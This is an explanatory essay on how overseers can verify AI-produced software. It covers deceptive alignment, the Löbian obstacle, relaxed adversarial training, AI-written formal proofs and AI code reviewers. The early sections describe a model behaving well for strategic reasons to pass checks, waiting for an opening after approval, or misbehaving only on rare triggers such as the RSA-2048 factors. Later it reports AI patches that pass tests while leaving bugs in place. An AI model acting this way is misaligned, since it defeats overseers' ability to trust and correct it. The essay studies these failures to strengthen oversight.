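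The model needs a learned goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, or it has no reason to protect that goal. It also needs a rough representation of what training rewards, and it has to predict that the threat of modification will end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether a model could meet these conditions from whether it is likely to. The grid example assumes the conditions are met, so it shows that the reasoning is coherent but gives no evidence of how often training produces such a model.

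A single check before release makes the last condition easier to meet, because the threat that the overseer will reject the artefact ends with approval. Continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval weakens the incentive to wait, although a model could still expect, rightly or wrongly, to find an opening later. More training may not help. Once a model behaves well for strategic reasons, its learned goal hardly affects its output, so training puts little pressure on that goal to change. Further training could instead make the model better at working out what training rewards.

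### A planner better than its overseer

An overseer can't predict an agent's choices in detail if the agent plans better than the overseer does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a novelist who had trouble writing about characters more intelligent than himself.

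*Vingean reflection* means reasoning about a system without being able to predict its exact outputs. The article *Vingean reflection* gives Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win. They could also be sure that it would never move a rook diagonally if its move generator produced only legal moves. A constraint on means can therefore be easier to verify than the quality of a plan. But the programmers had written the search themselves, whereas the data centre's overseer would have to find the equivalent parts in the agent's weights.

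### The Löbian obstacle

A creator that wants to approve a more capable successor has the same difficulty, since it can't predict the successor's acts. It could try to rely on shared standards of proof. Suppose the creator may start a successor only if it can prove, within a formal system *S*, that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor performs an act only after proving in the same system that the act is safe. The creator would like to argue as follows:

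1. If the successor performs an act, *S* proves that the act is safe.
2. If *S* proves that an act is safe, then the act is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

Step 1 follows from the successor's design. Step 2 is the claim that *S* can be trusted, which the creator can't generally prove within *S* because of *Löb's theorem*. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and it implies that *S* can prove "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true" only when *S* can already prove *A*.

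The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true". Adding the axiom "*A* is false" to *S* gives a larger system that proves that *S* does not prove *A*. The larger system is inconsistent only if *S* proves *A*, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, so *S* proves *A*.

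The creator could avoid step 2 by proving for itself that each of the successor's acts is safe, but it would need to know those acts in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and researchers call it the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example in which a machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved the very statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine may conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It therefore has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

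One repair is to let the machine act on "*A* is provable" as if it had proved *A*. Weaver shows that this settles the simple case but not the one that matters for a successor, where the creator may be able to prove "for every act, *S* proves that the act is safe" but not "every act is safe". Another repair is to give the creator a stronger system with an added axiom that *S* is sound. But according to a comment on the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, such an agent can trust others that use *S* but not those that use its own stronger system, so each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before. Weaver's own solution adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and it proves no false statement of arithmetic if *S* is sound. However, it cannot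 in general infer that an assertible statement is true, so the designers would have to let the machine act on assertibility alone.

The Löbian obstacle matters less to an overseer than to a creator confined to *S*. Weaver's machine may act once it has checked the assistant's proof, and the receiver in Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code does this for each program. The difficulty comes from approving future acts whose proofs nobody has seen. Even then, a human overseer can accept that *S* is sound, as mathematicians do with the axioms they use. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that the argument behind the obstacle would also prevent an agent from trusting its own reasoning, and treats it as the problem of induction in disguise.

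Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem also does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this to sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers have no reason to modify themselves. One proof relies on an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent's judgement of single acts fits its judgement of whole policies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a problem with unjustified trust, in which agents put off a task forever because they always trust their future selves to do it.

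### Checking a simpler property

An overseer who can't foresee everything a model might do could instead verify a general property that rules out dangerous acts. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this property *acceptability* and sets two conditions for it. People should be content with any model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptability should not make training much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does achieving nothing. Possible choices include corrigibility, the absence of deception, and *myopia*, which means caring only about the task at hand. A myopic model would have no reason to behave well now in order to pursue a different goal later. *Acceptability verification* is the attempt to establish that a model has the chosen property.

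Ordinary *adversarial training* uses a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and then penalises the model for that behaviour. This fails if the adversary can't produce an input that triggers the behaviour. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those primes can recognise them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them first. The model could also wait to misbehave until a date after the check, or until it sees news that it would receive only in real use.

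*Relaxed* adversarial training lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". For each description *α*, the overseer estimates two factors, and the penalty depends on the largest product:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr[\alpha]\times\Pr[\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha]$$

The first factor is how likely the situation is in real use, and the second is how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it occurs. With invented numbers for the data-centre agent, the estimates for a single request might be:

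| Situation | Chance that it occurs | Chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine request | 0.99 | 0.000001 | About 0.000001 |
| The operators' log is down | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

The penalty would come from the broken log, even though the agent is certain to misbehave in the RSA case. If the estimates are correct, no product can exceed the total chance of unacceptable behaviour, because each product counts only the bad cases that fit one description. A product equals the total only if its description covers every bad case. The adversary could offer "an input on which the agent misbehaves", which makes the second factor 1, but then the overseer has to estimate the first factor alone.

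The overseer can't estimate the second factor by running the model when nobody can produce the input. They have to look inside the model and work out which facts its decisions depend on, what it would do in situations nobody can stage, and what its search is optimising for. To make this possible, the essay suggests tools for inspecting finished models, training that rewards models for being easy to inspect, and designs that keep a model's predictions separate from its goal. An overseer should remain uncertain about an opaque model and reject it, just as a sound check rejects programs it can't verify. The hardest requirement is that some competitive model must be transparent enough to pass. The essay concludes that the approach has little chance of working if such transparency is impossible.

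### Objections

Training against a check also rewards models for deceiving it. At Google, for instance, an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning led it to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. Repeated submissions cause a similar problem even if the check plays no part in training. If a check misses 1% of bad models, and a creator submits 100 bad models whose chances of passing are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

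Supporters can reply that the check doesn't have to work on a model that is already deceptive. Training starts from a harmless model, and the overseer checks it often for a property, such as myopia, that it would have to lose before becoming deceptive. The model isn't yet trying to fool anyone, though training may still exploit a quirk in the check. This is the familiar problem of overfitting, and the overseer can look for it with other checks kept out of training. The reply is reasonable if dangerous changes happen slowly enough for the overseer to catch them before the model becomes deceptive. It doesn't help an overseer who receives only the finished artefact, so the owners should ask the creator for saved versions from throughout training, or run the training themselves. If a check finds a problem, they can then trace it to the version where it began and retrain from just before that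 point.

The objection that no suitable property exists is harder to answer. The property must rule out the forbidden conduct, be easy enough to check, and leave the artefact useful. A strictly myopic agent might be safe, but the data-centre agent has to plan cooling and loads hours ahead. Rule (c) forbids misleading the operators without defining what that means, and a requirement not to deceive would have the same gap. Requiring corrigibility raises the question of what counts as resisting correction. An overseer would also have to establish that a model remains acceptable as it learns more and has longer to think. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop once it learned the truth.

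For some jobs the owners can avoid the problem by keeping the search in ordinary code. A trained network could predict the temperatures each possible setting would produce, and a short program could choose among the permitted settings by a written formula. The overseer could then read the moves and the goal, as the programmers of Deep Blue could. The predictions might still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The network might also contain its own search, although Hubinger and colleagues expect built-in search to reduce the benefit of learning one. This design would suit the cooling controls much better than the agent, whose possible moves include any command or message it can write.

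## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written software

If the owners keep the search in ordinary code, the overseer has a program that a proof can cover. Necula doubted in 1997 that producers could supply such proofs for realistic programs, but language models can now do much of the proving. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which its model Claude proved a safety property of programs built from 123 open-source libraries. *Formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

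### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an *entry point*, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of existing tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it, the theorem for a compiled program *p* is

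$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB, } p \text{ exits normally on } x \text{ in the model machine}$$

Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally, which rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks in the code that stop the program if a condition is false) and memory-safety errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have covered them all.

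Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof system whose small core, the *kernel*, checks every step. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. By comparison, Necula and Lee's longest packet filter had 47 instructions. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them. The project took a few weeks.

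All 239 theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer, and they apply to a real computer only as far as it behaves like the model.

| The model assumes | The theorem does not cover |
|---|---|
| A single thread | Programs whose parts run at the same time and interfere with each other |
| A static binary, with all code in one file | Libraries that the operating system loads separately |
| A written description of how Linux behaves | Any respect in which real Linux differs from the description |
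| A fixed amount of memory | Runs with a different amount |
| A working RISC-V processor | Hardware faults, and versions compiled for other processors |

The last row matters in practice because x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V ones. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers one x86 program running on Linux from start to finish, and notes that x86 instructions are harder to model. Leip also explains that both projects worked on compiled code so that their proofs wouldn't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

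Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem holds only for the patched version. Anthropic is publishing specifications for other targets that it could not prove, so the figure of 239 is not a success rate.

None of the 239 theorems would enforce rule (a), the ban on contacting outside machines. A scheduler could fetch price forecasts from an outside server, exit normally, and still satisfy a no-crash theorem. Memory safety does matter for rule (a), though, because if a library has a buffer overflow, an attacker who sends the right input may be able to make the program run instructions that appear nowhere in its source code. An overseer who has found no statement in the scheduler that opens a connection still needs to know that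 the libraries it uses are free of such errors.

The method could also target rule (a) directly. A Linux program opens a connection by making a request, called a *system call*, to the operating system. If the model includes system calls, "never makes a system call that contacts an outside machine" is a safety property of a single run, like "never crashes".

### Harder properties

Three weeks later, Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications, and a team of other agents searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if the kernel of Lean, another proof language, checked it against the approved specification. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which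 contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions.

These theorems are about what an attacker can learn. One of them is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. AI-written proofs can therefore establish much more than the absence of crashes, but their scope here is also narrow. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the theorems for a test program that handles one-to-one messages. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels among the things the proofs leave out. A side channel is an indirect leak, for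 instance through the time a calculation takes.

People wrote Signal's code and the OSS-Fuzz libraries, and AI supplied only the proofs. In the cryptography library Verified Garbage (2026), language models wrote the programs as well. The library covers six families of processor, and its Lean proofs show that each routine computes the right function and takes the same time whatever the secret is. Constant running time is a rule about sets of runs, like the secrecy of the data centre's public load page. The developers let the models write assembly code as intricate as they like for speed, because the checker will reject any routine without a valid proof. An overseer could give a creator the same freedom on the same condition.

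### How often models succeed

These projects don't show how often a model would fail on a new program, but benchmarks give some idea. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, define *vericoding* as writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They released 12,504 specifications and tested ordinary language models on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. On most tasks a model had five attempts, and it received the checker's error messages after each failure.

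| Language | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 6,368 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps. But 4,006 of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version, so the table doesn't measure the difficulty of the languages alone. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the same classical algorithms as tasks in all three languages.

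Bursuc and colleagues searched every answer for attempts to cheat before running the checker. In Lean, for example, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof and lets the file compile with a warning. They also hid the unit tests, because a model that saw them could easily write a program that passed them all.

Progress has been fastest on an easier task, in which the program already exists and the model only has to restore missing proof hints. Bursuc and colleagues report that the share of problems solved on DafnyBench, a set of such tasks, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89%, and that 96% is the share solved by at least one model. Because the checker rejects every wrong answer, an overseer can try several models on the same proof without accepting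 a wrong one, so 96% is the relevant figure for anyone who can afford to run them all.

Results were far lower when a system had to write the specification too. On 687 programming problems from the VeriContest benchmark, the best published end-to-end success rate for a single model was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5. VCG, a system in which seven agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 divide up the work, reached 7.8%. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, who built VCG, warn in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) that the two had different budgets and procedures. Stronger models have appeared since. The gap between 82% and 8% suggests that success with a ready-made specification is a poor guide to success without one, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of writing specifications, because Bursuc and colleagues used different problems.

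### Valid proofs of too little

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, verified checker will reject it. This is a good argument about invalid proofs, but a creator can also supply a valid proof of a statement weaker than the rule.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this might happen. They reproduced an earlier system that asks a model to write each program in Dafny before translating it into Python, and ran it ten times on each of 164 standard problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. An `ensures` clause in Dafny states what must be true of a program's result, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had one that referred to a defined specification. The figures for two other sets of problems were 2.7% and 2.3%.

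The 1.9% overstates the problem, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. Their test counts only clauses that refer to a named definition, so it rejects a valid clause that states the requirement directly, such as "the result is twice the input". A firmer figure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and perform no illegal operation, but it had proved no general statement about their answers. The instructions had not asked for one, so the fault lay in treating acceptance by the verifier as correctness.

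The same thing could happen with rule (b), which limits changes in a server's load to 5 percentage points when the scheduler acts once every 61 seconds. Suppose the creator submits this:

```
predicate WithinLimit(step: real) { step <= 5.0 }

method NextStep(load: real, target: real) returns (step: real)
  requires 0.0 <= load <= 100.0 && 0.0 <= target <= 100.0
  ensures WithinLimit(step)
{
  step := target - load;
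  if step > 5.0 { step := 5.0; }
}
```

The proof is valid, but the specification named in the contract limits only increases in load, despite its reassuring name. If the load is 80 and the target is 20, the program cuts the load by 60 points at once. The contract would guarantee nothing if its `requires` line required a load both below 0 and above 100. No load meets that condition, so the verifier could prove any claim about the result, and the mistake would show up only when another verified program tried to call this one.

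An overseer can find gaps in a specification by testing it on behaviour it should reject. VeriContest includes such a check, which turns the specification into a small program and runs it on answers known to be right or wrong.

| Step | Allowed by rule (b)? | `step <= 5.0` | `-5.0 <= step <= 5.0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 20 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| −60 | No | Accepts | Rejects |

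The check is easy to run, but it finds only mistakes for which someone has supplied a wrong answer. Requiring a reference to a specification isn't enough either. VCG rejects any component without one, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but the most likely cause is a specification that missed part of the requirement. *SkillForge* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the verifier accepts a program and whether the program behaves like a trusted reference version.

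### Who writes the specification

The creator should not choose the statement it has to prove. In the Anthropic project, the statements came from existing fuzz tests, which left Claude little room to pick an easier target. The same concern applies to proofs in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) says the proof's strongest point is that it uses a definition of the hypothesis that mathematicians had already reviewed and placed in Lean's shared library. It explains that the most common way to fool a checker is to prove a slightly different statement.

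The owners of the data centre have no such library for "outside machine" or "mislead". They have to translate their rules into formal language, which can lose some of the meaning. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between languages, then asked a model to compare each translation with its original to catch errors such as a demanding condition becoming one that is always true. When they checked a random sample by hand, they still found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some of those faults came from the translation, and others came from incomplete specifications that people had written.

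Software often has no authoritative statement of what it should do. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs and differed on around 850. OpenNET describes these as known edge cases. The proof could still be valid, because it concerns a written description of CPython rather than CPython itself.

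In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) use agents to copy each CPython function into Lean line by line, then run the copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents attempt proofs only after this testing, and a second agent has to approve the result. By November 2026 the project had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* likewise reports that formal verification of a blockchain found faults that AI reviewers had missed. Attempting a proof can be worthwhile for the bugs alone, even if nobody finishes it.

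### What the proof rests on

Someone still has to read the trusted part. At 300 lines an afternoon, the 26,000 lines that the Signal proofs rely on would take nearly 90 afternoons. Much of that work needs doing only once, because a description of a processor can be reused for every later program on that processor, but the specification of each new artefact is extra work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

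Verified code also depends on other software that its proof may not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Proofs about a complete compiled program avoid this gap because they also cover the supporting code.

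The checker could have a bug too, and a creator that searches hard for proofs might find one by accident or on purpose. The usual defence is to run several independent checkers, so that a false proof has to exploit a bug in each. Six checkers have accepted the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who ran most of the checks, says he is more confident in it than in any other proof he has seen, although neither he nor anyone else understands it. An overseer could reach similar confidence in a proof about a scheduler, but more checkers would not help if the specification omits half of rule (b).

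### Can proof reach the world outside the computer?

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its code. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability. If *W* is the world model and *S* the specification, the verifier might prove

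$$\Pr_W[\text{the system violates } S]\le\varepsilon$$

for some small *ε*.

Suppose the owners want no rack in the data centre to reach 31°C. The controller reads the temperature once a minute and switches to full cooling whenever the reading is 30°C or more. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 1°C a minute and never rises under full cooling. If a reading is below 30°C, the temperature stays below 31°C until the next reading. If a reading is between 30°C and 31°C, full cooling keeps the temperature from rising. So a rack that starts below 30°C never reaches 31°C, however the scheduler distributes the jobs.

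The model can allow for known imperfections. If the sensor may read half a degree too low, the same argument gives a limit of 31.5°C. But if a fan fails, the temperature can rise even under full cooling, and the proof, though still valid, no longer applies to the building.

Critics consider this kind of failure unavoidable. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough, such as human biology, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Krentsel and colleagues' argument about the model gap supports the same view.

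Supporters can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that might happen, as an interval does in interval analysis. The one above, for example, doesn't specify how air moves. Sensors can also detect events that the model rules out, such as a temperature that rises under full cooling, and switch control to a simple backup. This works for the fan, but less well for a harm that is already complete when the sensors detect it, or for one that they don't measure. A model cautious enough to include everything may also make it impossible to prove any useful system safe.

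The 2026 results weaken the practical objection that proofs about real software take too much work. Claude wrote 239 of them in a few weeks, and the Signal proofs show that the method also works for subtle properties of a widely used program. These results make Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier look more practical. They are also some evidence that world models are feasible, because a description of a processor and an operating system is a small world model.

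But these worlds are unusually easy to describe, because engineers designed processors to follow written rules, and anyone can test a description against the real thing millions of times. The 2026 proofs don't cover buildings, markets or people, so the critics' main objection stands. The results on specifications also partly support the critics. If a tenth or more of the verified answers to short programming exercises still fail their tests, a complete specification of acceptable effects on the world looks a long way off.

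Constraints on means are better targets for proof than constraints on effects, because the overseer often needs to model only the computer itself. To prove that a program obeys rule (a), the overseer needs a model of the system calls and an up-to-date list of inside machines, but no account of what an outside machine would do with a message. Rule (b) requires little more, as long as the scheduler alone sets the load. Rule (d), in the form "never start a program that the checker has not passed", is also a condition on system calls.

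A world model for rule (c) would have to include the operators and what they come to believe, as well as the computer. For the fine-tuned agent, a proof could show that the small program that carries out its commands prevents it from contacting outside machines, whatever its weights contain. That program would also have to deliver the agent's messages to the operators, and no proof about the delivery would ensure that the messages are honest.

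## Tests of static analysers and AI reviewers on flawed code

Most programs an overseer has to approve will come without a proof, so the overseer has to rely on tools that look for faults. A conventional static analyser compares the code with patterns of known mistakes, and an *AI reviewer* is a language model that reads the code and reports what looks wrong. Both are usually unsound, unlike the interval analysis that checked the scheduler, so they can miss violations. To count these misses, researchers need programs whose flaws they already know.

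### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of this kind was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Systems built by seven teams then spent about 143 hours looking for flaws without human help, each with a budget of up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or visibly malfunction.

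The seven teams in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The often-repeated figures of 77% and 61% are based on an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA corrected. The 86% combines the results of all seven teams, so it overstates what any one system would have caught.

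DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the runner-up, Trail of Bits, shows that this is the cost per success of any kind, including a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each different planted flaw found. The cost per flaw is higher partly because seven teams were hunting for the same flaws.

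Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws under ideal conditions to see how much the teams' systems had added.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Zhang and colleagues credit most of the 22 extra finds to language models, which could read the code and work out what sort of input would reach the flaw. Many of the teams' misses had mundane causes. Some systems ran out of disk space, one treated several flaws in the same function as duplicates, and two of the top three teams' systems stopped working partway through. A crashed checker and a clean program both produce no reports, so an overseer has to treat a crashed check as a rejection.

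This part of the contest did little to test for false alarms, because a crash proves that something is wrong. In a smaller part that did test for them, the organisers sent out 13 reports in the format that static analysers use, of which eight were correct and five were false. Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement classified 10 and 9 of them correctly, hardly better than the 8 they would have got by calling every report correct. Three other teams mainly waited to give a verdict until they had an input that triggered the reported flaw. They were right in 14 of their 16 verdicts, but they could not dismiss a false report this way, since failing to find an input does not prove that the report is false.

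### Analysers compared with AI reviewers

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compares language models directly with static analysers. The models had better F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are right, but they raised more false alarms and could not give a flaw's exact location. The paper recommends conventional tools for audits of critical systems because they are more precise. An overseer might reasonably accept more false alarms to catch more flaws, since a false alarm takes some time to read but a missed violation goes into service.

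Static analysis and fuzzing can miss many flaws. The maintainer of radare2, a program of over a million lines for analysing other software, had used both on it for years. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the 372 vulnerability reports he then received from a scanner built on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. He tested every report and found no false alarms, and each report included an input that reproduced the fault. He had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool reported earlier in the year, so that tool had also missed hundreds of flaws, unless the flaws were introduced later.

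Different methods also miss different flaws. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the AI reviewer BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Their findings overlapped by 25% in the bug records and by roughly 60% in dedicated experiments. Nobody knows how many flaws both tools missed. On either overlap figure, an overseer who ran only one tool would have missed a good part of what the other found.

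Reports of false alarms vary widely. CyberScoop reports that Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers confirmed over 90% of the 1,752 serious ones they examined. By contrast, *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Mahon, 2026) found that several language models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none. When allowed to edit the code repeatedly, they broke correct programs at a higher rate than they fixed faulty ones, and often kept adding and removing the same change indefinitely. The models and tasks differed, but part of the gap probably comes from whether the model has to demonstrate a bug or only assert it.

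### Rules that nobody wrote down

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". The data-centre owners' rules are program-specific, so a crash detector will not flag a scheduler that breaks one.

An *oracle* is a tester's method of telling right behaviour from wrong. Crashes provide an oracle for almost any program, but there is no comparable oracle for *logic bugs*. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as cases where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs are the closest equivalent in ordinary software to a broken constraint on means. The database that stored seeds instead of its clients' data had this kind of fault.

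In a study covering historical bugs and a search for new ones, Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three of the AI Cyber Challenge, where the team that coordinated 53 components came fifth. An overseer should probably try a plain AI review first, and use a more elaborate arrangement only if it does better on known bugs.

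An earlier project shows how a model can supply the missing oracle. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that works in five steps:

1. It reads a piece of code, its documentation and the places that use it.
2. It proposes properties that ought to hold, for example that splitting a list and rejoining the pieces gives back the original.
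3. It writes tests that generate many inputs and look for a counterexample.
4. It runs them and considers whether a failure is a real bug or a bad test, and whether a pass was trivial.
5. It reports the bug if it is confident.

The agent found, for instance, that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers, without crashing, when drawing from a distribution that has only positive ones. The fourth step matters because a test can pass for the wrong reason. In one run, the agent noticed that its test suppressed the failure, corrected the test, and found a bug.

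The agent produced 984 reports across more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs. After a model ranked all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. These figures don't measure how many logic bugs the agent missed.

One of the invalid reports was about a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function used a different calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct. Likewise, an AI reviewer might notice that the data centre's scheduler sends data to a backup supplier, but the owners would have to decide whether the supplier counts as an outside machine.

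### Code that an AI wrote

People wrote most of the code in these tests, but the clearest evidence about checking AI-written code comes from patches, which are small programs written to satisfy a check. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. To pass the automatic checks, each patched program had to build, survive the triggering input and pass its functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

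| Agent | Patches that passed every automatic check | Wrong on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| A specialised patching agent | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of rounds, without repairing the cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges. All of these patches passed the checks. The percentages are the share of passing patches that were wrong, so the checks may still have caught a high share of all the wrong patches.

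Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet still have this problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in real software. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added fragile code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues chose complex cases, so the failure rate on routine code may be much lower.

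### When violations are rare

Suppose that 1 program in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a reviewer flags 90% of the programs that break it and 5% of those that don't. The share of flagged programs that really break the rule is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.05\times 0.999}\approx 1.8\%$$

Out of 10,000 programs, 10 break the rule and the reviewer flags 9 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 that follow it. At one afternoon per program, a person would need about two years of working afternoons to investigate every flagged program, and would find about 55 false alarms for every real violation. They would probably no longer be reading carefully by the end.

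The same reviewer looks far better where violations are common:

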